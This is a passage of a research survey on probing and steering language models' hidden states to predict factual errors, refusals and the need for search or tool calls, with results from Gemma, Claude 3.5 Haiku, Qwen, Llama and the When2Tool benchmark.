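Hidden states added little to a baseline that already included the problem's difficulty. On 1,164 further problems, they raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.681 to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the increase (−0.006 to 0.109) includes zero, so they may add nothing.

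The probe ranked the right answer above a wrong answer to the same problem in 74% of 73 pairs. DeBERTa did so in 72% and the word-frequency classifier in 75%, so the visible text contains much the same information. Most of the probe's success came from pairs in which the wrong answer came sooner, which suggests that it detects when the model answers too soon. On GSM8K it ranked the right answer higher in only 53% of pairs, close to chance. A probe that reads only the question can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, because it gives them all the same score.

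### When a text classifier is enough

A text classifier is a reasonable choice when users' questions resemble the labelled ones, or when the model is available only through an interface that hides its activations. The UAR comparison suggests that using one lowers accuracy by roughly two to five points. An operator can also run a text classifier before choosing which model should answer.

If the hidden states are available, a probe is usually the better choice even if it mostly reads difficulty. It adds almost no computation, while a text classifier is another model to run. Whether the information is private to the model matters little as long as the probe predicts at least as well as the classifier. There is also no reason to use a second model's hidden states, since the best external probe never beat the model's own probe by more than 0.014 AUROC on the full factual sets.

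The model's own states are most likely to add information in three situations:

- **New subjects.** On new ParaRel domains, the text classifier was close to guessing at 0.576 while the probe kept 0.703. The trivia direction showed the same advantage on cities and notable people.
- **Changes to the model.** A text classifier gives the same score before and after fine-tuning until someone relabels the questions, whereas Gottesman and Geva's entity scores responded to it.
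- **Facts that similar models have learned unevenly.** Here the disagreement results put a low ceiling on what to expect from current linear probes.

For mathematics, the evidence gives no reason to expect a model's hidden states to contain private information about whether its answers are correct. A good text-based predictor or a probe on another model's hidden states should therefore predict correctness equally well.

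### Controls for a convincing study

Any claim that a probe reads a model's own knowledge needs most of these checks:

- **Strong text baselines.** The classifiers should have the same labels and the same text as the probe. One is too few, given the range from 0.552 to 0.770 on the logic problems.
- **External probes in both directions.** Each model should predict both itself and the other, so that a generally better representation doesn't pass for self-knowledge.
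- **New topics and formats.** The test set should include domains absent from training, with two-way choices reported separately.
- **Disagreements, with absolute scores.** A lead of 0.03 means something different at 0.53 than at 0.80.
- **A combined model.** Adding the model's own states to a baseline of text, token probabilities and another model's hidden states measures what they contribute, without the handicap that the disagreement test puts on external probes. The uncertainty interval should treat all answers to one question as a single unit.
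- **A change in knowledge with the question held fixed.** Teaching the model a fact should raise the probe's score for questions about that fact and leave similar questions alone. No text classifier can pass this test, because the text stays the same.

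## How models register known and unknown entities

To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads from its hidden states, researchers change those states while the model is running and check whether its output changes. If strengthening a direction in the hidden state makes a model decline questions it would otherwise answer, that direction affects refusals. The experiments below measure refusals instead of searches, but the two are related because a system could search whenever the model would otherwise say it doesn't know.

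### Sparse autoencoders

Before changing a direction, researchers need to find one with a readable meaning. Single entries of a hidden state rarely have one, because a model represents more concepts than the state has entries, so each entry contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from ordinary text, without labels, and works in two steps:

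a = f(h·W_enc + b_enc)

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b_dec

The encoder weights W_enc and constants b_enc give every direction d in the dictionary a score. The function f sets scores below a learned threshold to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The resulting numbers a are the activations, and a direction together with its activation is a feature. Training minimises

|h − reconstruction|² + λ · (number of non-zero activations)

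Suppose h = (3, 4), b_dec is 0, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together reproduce h with activations of 3 and 4, and the third reproduces it alone with an activation of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 2λ for the pair and λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses a dictionary of 32,768 directions for Qwen3-1.7B and describes each hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers, with 50 of the directions. The dictionary explained only about half of the variation in the states studied, so a concept missing from it may still be present in the model.

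Researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of any direction in the dictionary to its hidden state, as CtrlA does with its honesty direction. In the example, adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) changes h to (4.2, 5.6), as if the feature's activation had been 7.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for features that distinguish entities a model knows from those it doesn't. They used existing autoencoders for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The entities were basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. The team discarded the rest and took hidden states at the last token of each name.

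A feature's separation score is the share of known entities on which it is active minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse for unknown-entity features. An unknown-entity feature active on 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones scores 0.7. The team wanted features that work for every type of entity, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. A feature with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 therefore ranks below one that scores 0.6 on all four. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens.

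The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, separation rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. Its top known-entity feature was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and its top unknown-entity feature on "Wilson Brown" (a made-up player), "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs, unknown-entity features were active more often and known-entity features less often. Llama 3.1 8B had similar features, found with a separate set of autoencoders.

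The misspelling "Michael Joordan" also activated the unknown-entity feature, so the feature may detect an unfamiliar string of tokens rather than a lack of facts about the person. The two usually occur together in ordinary questions, but a name can be familiar even when the model has stored few facts about the person.

### Steering refusals in Gemma

Ferrando and colleagues steered the 2-billion-parameter chat model using features from autoencoders trained on the base model, before Google had trained it to chat and to decline some questions. They tested the chat model on 100 questions about unknown entities, adding each feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types, and in one example the model declined a question about a famous basketball player.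 Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without steering.

The steering vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, and steering with ten random features at the same strength served as a control. The size of the vector still affects how often the model refuses. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal*, steering the same Gemma model along a different refusal direction turned 87% of its wrong answers into refusals when the vector was very large. When the vector was shorter than the hidden state, steering turned 30% to 40% into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions.

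Ferrando's team also ran a test that needs no large push. They removed the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state, changing each row r of the matrix to

r′ = r − (r·d)d

where d has length 1. If d is (1, 0), a row of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the matrix can no longer write anything along d. Refusals fell sharply. Together, the two tests are good evidence that this direction contributes to refusals in the 2-billion-parameter model: adding it produces refusals and removing it prevents many. Steering had similar but weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

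The features also affect how the model looks up facts. In Gemma, attention heads in early layers combine information from a name's tokens at the last one, and later heads copy attributes from there to the position where the answer begins. The team located these heads by activation patching, which copies parts of the hidden states from a run with a known entity into a run with an unknown one and measures how far this restores the known-entity prediction. The later heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known entities, and strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. The unknown-entity feature may both encourage a refusal and make the facts harder to retrieve.

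The internal signal for whether an entity is known has less influence on what the model reports about itself. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma favoured "Yes" even for unknown ones. Steering shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown entities. This partly fits the poor record of stated confidence, since a model can register that a name is unfamiliar and still answer that it knows it.

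Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features at the end of the question and found one in the older Gemma 2B chat model, at layer 13 of 18. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732 on questions the model didn't refuse, about the same as the weaker trivia directions in *No Answer Needed*. Training the feature didn't involve labels for right and wrong answers, but the team used such labels to select it. They didn't steer it, so its role in the model's answers is unknown.

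### Default refusal in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, made of 30 million features across all layers. For a given prompt, they graphed which features strengthen or weaken others on the way to the output. The substitute is imperfect, so the graph is only a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the same features in the original model.

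Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that in Claude, features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default. When a question names someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, known-entity features suppress these default features and the model answers. When the question names someone unknown, such as "Michael Batkin", the default features stay active and the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, or suppressed the features for an unknown name or for being unable to answer, Claude quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

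A familiar name can cause a false answer through the same circuit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refusal signal is 1 − 1.5 × familiarity and the model declines if the signal is above 0. Jordan has a familiarity of 1, so the signal is −0.5 and the model correctly answers. Batkin has a familiarity of 0, so the signal is 1 and the model declines. A minor author might have a familiarity of 0.8 if the model has often seen the name but learned nothing else about the person. The signal is then −0.2, so the model answers with a made-up fact. Anthropic reports that such false answers also occur without any intervention.

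A system that used the known-entity features to decide when to search would skip this search. KEEN might do better because its training labels are based on correct answers rather than familiarity, but it also gives only one score per name.

Lindsey and colleagues have strong evidence for the prompts they examined but little beyond them. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successful cases as proof that a mechanism exists, without claiming that it is general. Outside researchers can't check the result directly because Claude's hidden states aren't public.

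### One fact known, another missing

Most mistakes a model makes about a well-known person concern a single attribute. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B could recall some attributes but not others for 1,865 of 3,669 entities, just over half. Entity features can't separate questions about attributes the model can recall from questions about those it can't, so the team trained linear probes on the last token of prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is".

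The labels differ from those in most probing studies. A fact counts as known if more of the right answer's tokens are among the model's 500 most probable predictions than in the least probable 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse holds. A "known" fact is therefore one where the right answer is somewhere near the top of the model's predictions, even if the model wouldn't answer correctly. Leaving out facts that fit neither label makes the task easier.

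On these labels, the probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.90 for both Gemma 2 models. The table shows how well a Gemma 2 2B probe trained on plain prompts worked on altered ones.

| Change to the test prompt | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.820 | 0.896 |
| Single quotation marks around the name | 0.802 | 0.882 |
| Unrelated sentence added in front | 0.791 | 0.871 |
| The same query added in front as a question | 0.756 | 0.856 |
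| Three facts about different entities added in front | 0.753 | 0.845 |
| Three facts about the same entity added in front | 0.650 | 0.771 |

Punctuation and irrelevant text did little harm. Facts about the same entity, which most resemble a retrieved passage, did the most. This is a reason to doubt the scores in systems such as CBDR, which apply a probe trained on bare questions to prompts with passages. Some of the drop could also come from outdated labels, because one fact about a film may help the model recall another that it couldn't recall from the original prompt.

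Tamoyan and colleagues report that the signal strengthens with size in the Pythia models, but this depends on the measure:

| Model | Always guessing the common label | Probe accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.551 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.803 | 0.831 | 0.842 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.746 | 0.827 | 0.857 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.674 | 0.794 | 0.846 |

The probe's lead over guessing grows from 0 to 0.12 with model size, but only because larger models know more of the facts, which makes guessing less accurate. The signal, measured by AUROC, is nearly absent at 70 million parameters and hardly changes from 1.4 billion upwards. It appeared early in training in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

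None of these comparisons includes a text classifier. A release year is made of common tokens that could easily be among the top 500 predictions for any film, so the probe may partly be detecting which relations have easy answers. The experiments also involve no interventions, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't identify which parts of the model produce or use the signal.

### False answers built on real associations

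Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may say that he was born there. He was born in Honolulu, but the model's answer comes from a real association between Obama and Chicago. By contrast, a model with no information about a private citizen may produce a plausible city.

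To separate the two kinds of error, the team gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 incomplete statements based on Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from later tokens to the person's or thing's name and measured how far the output probabilities moved. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q:

JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

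If two possible answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the block and 0.5 each after it, JS is about 0.10 (with natural logarithms). If the probabilities don't change, JS is 0. An error counts as associated if its JS is above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated.

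The next table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers. The first three signals are trained probes.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
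| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All five signals detect unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. The probe at the end of the prompt gives some information about associated errors, while token probabilities and page views give none. Cheang and colleagues found that sampling repeated answers and comparing them also detects associated errors poorly.

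A good overall score can hide this weakness. A probe's AUROC against a mixture of errors is the average of its AUROCs against each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the errors. With Llama's proportions, a single probe that matched both results in the table would score 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or about 0.89.

The team's group definitions exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Associated errors were selected to depend on the name more than the average correct answer does, and unassociated errors to depend on it less, so any signal related to that dependence will separate unassociated errors from correct answers but not associated ones. The team acknowledges this for the attention measurements but reports that other measurements agree. Corrupting the hidden states at the name has similar effects on associated errors and correct answers, and their states at the end of the prompt overlap. Regardless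 of how the groups are labeled, the AUROCs show that a large group of errors is hard to detect.

Differences in labeling explain much of the gap between this result and the 0.90 that Tamoyan's team found for single attributes. If a model ranks "Chicago" first and "Honolulu" second as Obama's birthplace, Tamoyan's team counts the fact as known because the right answer is among the top 500 predictions, while Cheang's team counts the model's answer as an error. A probe trained on Tamoyan's labels would learn to predict that no search is needed in this case.

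### Which errors a retrieval probe would miss

Associated errors occur mostly with well-known subjects. In the group with the fewest page views, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the group with the most, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore make up about 1% of mistakes about obscure subjects and 29% of mistakes about popular ones.

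Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors. It refused 28% of questions that led to associated errors, no more often than it refused questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for associated errors only to 33%.

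Suppose a retrieval system searched at the same rates, and that these rates held for 1,000 questions about popular subjects:

| Closed-book answer | Questions | Searches | No search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 520 | 153 | 367 |
| Associated error | 140 | 39 | 101 |
| Unassociated error | 340 | 279 | 61 |

The system would miss 162 errors, and 62% of them would be associated errors. Missing these matters because popular subjects tend to be well documented, so a search would often find the right answer.

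### Refusals that follow a date in Qwen

Not all models refuse by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions: 143 about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts that were probably in its training data, and 488 about the period after training. The model answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. All 147 refusals were to questions about the period after training, nearly all of which name a year. The refusals typically began with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The model got 156 of the 296 questions about older facts wrong and refused none of them.

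A date after the model's training can lead it to refuse a question, but it still answered 246 such questions wrongly. Among the questions about that period that it failed, a probe on the hidden state distinguished refusals from wrong answers 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier based on the question's text. The model's decision to refuse therefore shows in its hidden state. There is less evidence that the hidden state also shows whether the model knows the answer, because the probe for correct answers beat the best text-based classifier by only 2.4 points, which is within the noise.

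The paper then reports steering the model once along the refusal direction, just before the first word of the reply. When the added vector was slightly smaller than the hidden state, 97% of 30 originally wrong answers began with refusal wording, but only 30% became complete refusals. The rest began with "As of…" and then gave an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state had about the same effect. Steering strongly in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. The direction thus controls how the reply opens, and the model continues from those words with whatever facts it has.

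The dictionary contained a feature for the refusal opening, which was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers. It contained no comparable feature for wrong answers, only features for topic, phrasing and format. The search could have missed such a feature, because the dictionary covered one layer and explained half of the variation. The search also covered only the end of the prompt, near the top of the model, while Ferrando and colleagues found their features at the name, in the middle layers. Qwen may therefore register that a name is unfamiliar without using that information to refuse.

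Llama 3.2 3B, another small model, refused 97.5% of the questions it failed to answer about the period after its training. It also refused 62.9% of a sample of PopQA questions, compared with 1.7% for Qwen3-1.7B. PopQA asks about things such as a person's occupation, so a recent date can't explain those refusals. Llama's hidden states were also more informative about whether it answered correctly. On PopQA, a probe beat the best text classifier by 24.9 points for Llama but by only 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the gap. The paper suggests that the gap comes from Llama's later training, which included refusals for questions the model had confidently answered wrongly. This is plausible, but the model families differ in many other ways.

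### Where the mechanism is established

The best-supported mechanism, though narrow, involves directions in Gemma 2 2B's hidden states that indicate whether a name is familiar to the model. These directions influence whether its chat version refuses to answer. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B show the same pattern with weaker effects.

These results don't establish that Gemma refuses by default, although *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* groups it with Claude as a model that does. The unmodified model refused only some questions about unknown entities, and strengthening the known-entity feature barely reduced refusals. The clearest effect in Gemma came from an unknown-entity feature that promotes refusal, whereas in Claude known-entity features suppress a refusal that is already active. The only direct evidence for a default-refusal circuit comes from selected prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.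 Qwen3-1.7B's behaviour suggests that it doesn't refuse by default.

No intervention has yet shown a comparable mechanism for individual facts in these models. An unfamiliar name is a good reason for a retrieval system to search, but a familiar name is only a weak reason not to, because the model may recognise the person and still get the requested fact wrong.

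## Reading the need for search in tool-using agents

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, while it works on a task. It can look up what it doesn't know, but it also tends to call tools when it doesn't need them. Sun and colleagues gave 750 easy tasks to Llama 3.3 70B, which solves about three quarters of such tasks without tools, and it made 1,482 tool calls.

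The tasks come from When2Tool, a benchmark the team built to study this decision. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and three levels of difficulty. Fifteen involve a single step and supply 900 training tasks and 2,250 test tasks. The other three chain three steps. A third of the environments test calculation, from 20 + 20 to products of numbers in the billions. Another third test knowledge, from the capital of France to facts about things that don't exist. The rest test whether the model can follow a procedure reliably, such as working out what a program will print.

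Linear probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted which tasks each of six models would fail without tools. Their AUROC was 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and as high as 0.96 for Qwen3-14B. Probes that predict closed-book errors on ordinary questions usually score between 0.7 and 0.85. The tasks probably explain most of this difference.

### Invented names in the hard tasks

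Only three of the 15 single-step environments, or 450 of the 2,250 test tasks, require facts. The knowledge category also includes computing hashes and decoding ciphers, where the model lacks a procedure rather than a fact. Calculation and program tracing differ even more from retrieval, because the length of a number or a loop shows how hard the task is.

The hard factual questions concern invented entities, such as the year the "Accord of Velmorath" was signed. No model can have learned the answers, but the questions are also easy to recognise. The unknown-entity features in Gemma are active on made-up names, so a probe could pass this part of the test by detecting an unfamiliar string. Some hard tasks are even easier to spot because they use invented hash algorithms with names such as "MURMUR_CUSTOM". A question about Michael J. Fox's birthplace contains no such cue. The medium questions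 are closer to real ones (the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas, the number of tiles in a Mahjong set), and the probes for all six models did worst on medium tasks.

The paper reports AUROC by difficulty but not by category, so its results don't show how well the probes work on factual questions alone. Without tools, Qwen3-4B solves 74% of easy tasks, 61% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones, so a score based only on difficulty would have an AUROC of about 0.74. The model's probe scores 0.95 overall and between 0.91 and 0.95 within each level, so it detects more than difficulty level. But success rates still differ between environments within a level. The model can't recall an invented treaty, so nearly all its successes on hard tasks must come from other environments, and a probe that recognised the type of task would rank the hard tasks well.

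Sun and colleagues tested this partly by training another probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones, without data on which tasks the model had failed. When they used each probe to control Qwen3-4B's tool calls, the difficulty probe led to 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.456 for the original probe. Training on the model's own failures therefore improved accuracy by only 2.6 points in this comparison. The team acknowledges that the result doesn't rule out surface cues, and their baselines don't include a text-only classifier.

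The test of transfer between environments is also easy. For each category, the team trained a probe on three of the five environments and tested it on all five, so most of the test tasks came from familiar environments. No probe was tested on a different category, such as facts after training on arithmetic. The trade-off between tool calls and accuracy was close to the original probe's.

A more demanding test used six sets of real questions from Search-o1, a framework for models that search while they reason. Without retraining, Qwen3-4B's probe had an AUROC of 0.73 on Natural Questions, 0.79 on TriviaQA, 0.74 on HotpotQA, 0.80 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 0.70 on MuSiQue and 0.68 on Bamboogle, a small set of multi-step questions. The probe transferred well, given that it was trained largely on arithmetic, ciphers and code. Training on half of each dataset gave scores of 0.64 to 0.84. On real questions,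 the agent probes therefore perform about as well as ordinary closed-book probes, and the figure of 0.96 is weak evidence of how well they predict the need for search.

### Opening the reply with the probe's decision

Predicting that a tool is unnecessary doesn't stop the model from calling it. Sun and colleagues' method, Probe&Prefill, therefore uses the prediction to write the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probe's estimated likelihood that a tool is necessary is above a threshold, the sentence says that the model needs a tool. Otherwise, it says that the model can solve the task directly. The model then writes the rest of the reply.

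Raising the threshold reduces the number of calls. The probe adds less than a millisecond. The model can still ignore the sentence. The table shows the results on the 2,250 single-step tasks with a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy by default | Change in accuracy (points) | Calls by default | Calls with Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | +0.1 | 2,709 | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | −0.7 | 2,118 | 1,309 |
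| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | −1.3 | 2,211 | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | −4.0 | 2,404 | 1,155 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | −9.8 | 3,708 | 2,381 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | +5.2 | 4,377 | 2,871 |

On average, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points, but accuracy fell by almost ten points for the smaller Llama model and rose by five for the larger one. The probe probably had little to do with that gain. Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 should have changed the larger Llama's behaviour a lot, but its calls only fell from 2,976 to 2,804 and its accuracy stayed near 88% to 89%. Having an opening sentence, whatever it said, seems to have helped the model. When the team forced the format of the reply so that the model had to follow the probe, accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 56.0%. The results for the four Qwen models are more reliable, and their averages are similar to the overall ones, with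 39% fewer calls and a 1.5-point drop in accuracy.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the same 900 tasks raised its accuracy to 91.3% but didn't reduce its tool calls. The training data had direct answers for tasks where the model had succeeded and tool calls for tasks where it had failed. Fine-tuning on 6,000 tasks didn't reduce tool calls either. Sun's team notes that a better training objective might reduce them.

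To compare the probe with other signals, the team kept the same opening sentences and changed only the signal used to choose between them. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy and calls per task at settings with similar numbers of calls.

| Signal | More calls | Fewer calls |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 90.4% / 0.759 | 84.8% / 0.456 |
| Probability of "No" when asked if it can manage without tools | 87.1% / 0.757 | 81.4% / 0.497 |
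| Probability that the reply opens with a tool call | 85.6% / 0.760 | 78.4% / 0.449 |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 | – | 82.4% / 0.519 |

Stated confidence has no entry in the first column because so many of its scores were tied that three of the five settings behaved identically. The probe beats asking the model by about three points, a larger advantage than hidden states had in SeaKR. But the probe had 900 labelled examples while the other signals had none, and it loses its lead at the lowest number of calls. Its largest advantages in the paper are over prompts that make the Llama models reason about whether they need a tool. These are less informative because the models' outputs described an intention to call a tool but almost never contained a valid call, which is a failure of format rather than self-knowledge.

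### Fewer searches on real questions

The largest saving on the Search-o1 questions is 56%, on 2WikiMultihopQA. Adding a baseline that simply tells Qwen3-4B it must use the tool helps show where this saving comes from. Each table cell gives accuracy and the total number of searches for 250 questions (63 for Bamboogle).

| Dataset | Default prompt | "Must use the tool" | Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
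| Natural Questions | 44.8% / 263 | 44.8% / 252 | 42.0% / 248 |
| TriviaQA | 69.6% / 344 | 68.8% / 289 | 69.2% / 275 |
| HotpotQA | 26.0% / 802 | 26.0% / 367 | 28.8% / 404 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.4% / 670 | 36.0% / 312 | 39.2% / 297 |
| MuSiQue | 19.6% / 829 | 20.4% / 362 | 20.4% / 431 |
| Bamboogle | 25.4% / 188 | 30.2% / 78 | 34.9% / 87 |

With the default prompt, the model searched almost three times for each 2WikiMultihopQA question. Telling it that tool use was mandatory cut searches by 53%, nearly as much as the probe did. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from fewer repeated searches rather than from recognising questions that need no search. On Natural Questions, where the model already searched about once per question, Probe&Prefill cut searches by 6% and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

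Probe&Prefill is about three points more accurate than the mandatory prompt on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, a difference of seven or eight questions on each. But the team picked the best threshold for each dataset using results on the test questions, so part of that lead may be luck. The most convincing case of selective search is on TriviaQA, where a threshold of 0.3 cut searches by 39% from the default, to 211, and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, to 68.0%.

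The probe can also help a model that calls tools too rarely. On the benchmark's 450 three-step tasks, Llama 3.3 70B made 82% more calls with Probe&Prefill, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%. Here too, the mandatory prompt produced much of the gain, reaching 77.8% accuracy with fewer calls.

### Needing a tool and calling one

Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need a tool but fail to act on that knowledge. Cheng, Fan and colleagues examine this claim in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026). They trained one probe to predict whether a model needs a tool and another to predict whether it will call one. They ran four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems, with a calculator available, and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, with a search tool available.

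Under their rule, a model needs a tool for a question if it gets even one of ten sampled answers wrong without tools. This is as strict as UAR's labelling rule. The rule also affects the size of the gap. The share of TruthfulQA questions needing a tool would average 22.5% with five samples instead of ten, and 31.4% with fifteen.

The table compares the need for tool calls with the model's behaviour on TruthfulQA. A mismatch is either a necessary call the model didn't make or an unnecessary call it made. The last column, calculated from the same counts, shows what the mismatch would have been if the model had never called the tool.

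| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Mismatch | Mismatch with no calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69 | 146 | 108 | 494 | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 153 | 189 | 372 | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 130 | 122 | 467 | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58 | 164 | 104 | 491 | 32.8% | 27.2% |

All four models would have had fewer mismatches if they had never searched. On arithmetic, the mismatch rate ranged from 26.5% to 54.0%. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 1,526 problems where it didn't need it, while Llama 3.2 3B failed to call it on 1,559 problems where it did.

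The team scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and outcomes and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The probes for calling scored 0.4 or higher at most of the layers and positions the team tried. The probes for need reached that score over large regions on arithmetic but much smaller ones on TruthfulQA. In Llama 3.1 70B, which the team added as a check on scale, 86% of positions reached 0.4 on arithmetic and 40% on TruthfulQA. The team suggests that a long sum looks difficult, while the wording of a factual question reveals little about whether the model can answer it. The TruthfulQA result is more relevant to retrieval systems.

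Cheng, Fan and colleagues then measured the angle between the two probes' weights. At the last token in the late layers, which determine how the reply begins, the weights were nearly at right angles. In the 70B model, the cosine similarity at the final layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. They present this as the reason models' awareness of their limits doesn't lead to tool calls.

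The angles between the probes' weights may only reflect the mismatch between when the model calls a tool and when it needs one. If calls and needs are almost unrelated, a probe trained on one should have little in common with a probe trained on the other. The correlation between needing and calling, calculated from the paper's counts, ranges from −0.07 to 0.23 across the eight combinations of model and dataset. Probe weights at right angles also don't rule out shared information, for the same reasons that apply to Azizian's comparisons.

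Steering gives firmer evidence about calling, because it shows that the direction for calls influences behaviour. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states along this direction corrected at least 98% of its mismatches on both datasets. For Qwen3-8B the rate was at least 94% in three of four conditions, but only 66% when the team tried to induce necessary searches on TruthfulQA. The team describes its evidence about the direction for need as correlational. It has no comparable test for that direction, because no output directly shows whether a model has detected that it needs a tool.

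To find where mismatches arise, the team compared each question's label for need with the probe's prediction and the model's action. In most mismatches, the probe was right and the action was wrong, often when the probe's output was close to 0 or 1. The team calls this the knowing-doing gap. The term overstates the evidence, since a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

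The practical result doesn't depend on that interpretation. The team forced a tool call whenever the probe predicted need and blocked it otherwise. On questions the probe hadn't seen, the TruthfulQA mismatch fell from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Because the model always followed the probe, these are the probe's own error rates. Never searching gives a mismatch of 26% to 28%, so the probe's advantage over that baseline is modest for Qwen and substantial for Llama. On arithmetic, the mismatch fell to 9.4% for Qwen and 14.8% for Llama. The paper doesn't report whether the final answers improved, and fewer mismatches don't guarantee that retrieval helped.

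Asking the models directly to decide first whether they needed a tool worked badly. Three models' yes-or-no answers correlated with actual need at between −0.04 and 0.19 on TruthfulQA, and Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to every question. Asking also changed whether the models called the tool on 18% to 49% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. An experiment that asks for a self-assessment may therefore not show how the same agent behaves in ordinary use.

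### A tendency set by the prompt

If need has so little influence on whether a model calls a tool, something else must drive the decision. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, October 2026) traces it to the wording of the prompt. The experiments mainly used Qwen3-8B, which starts a tool call with a special marker, so the first token of its reply shows whether it is calling a tool.

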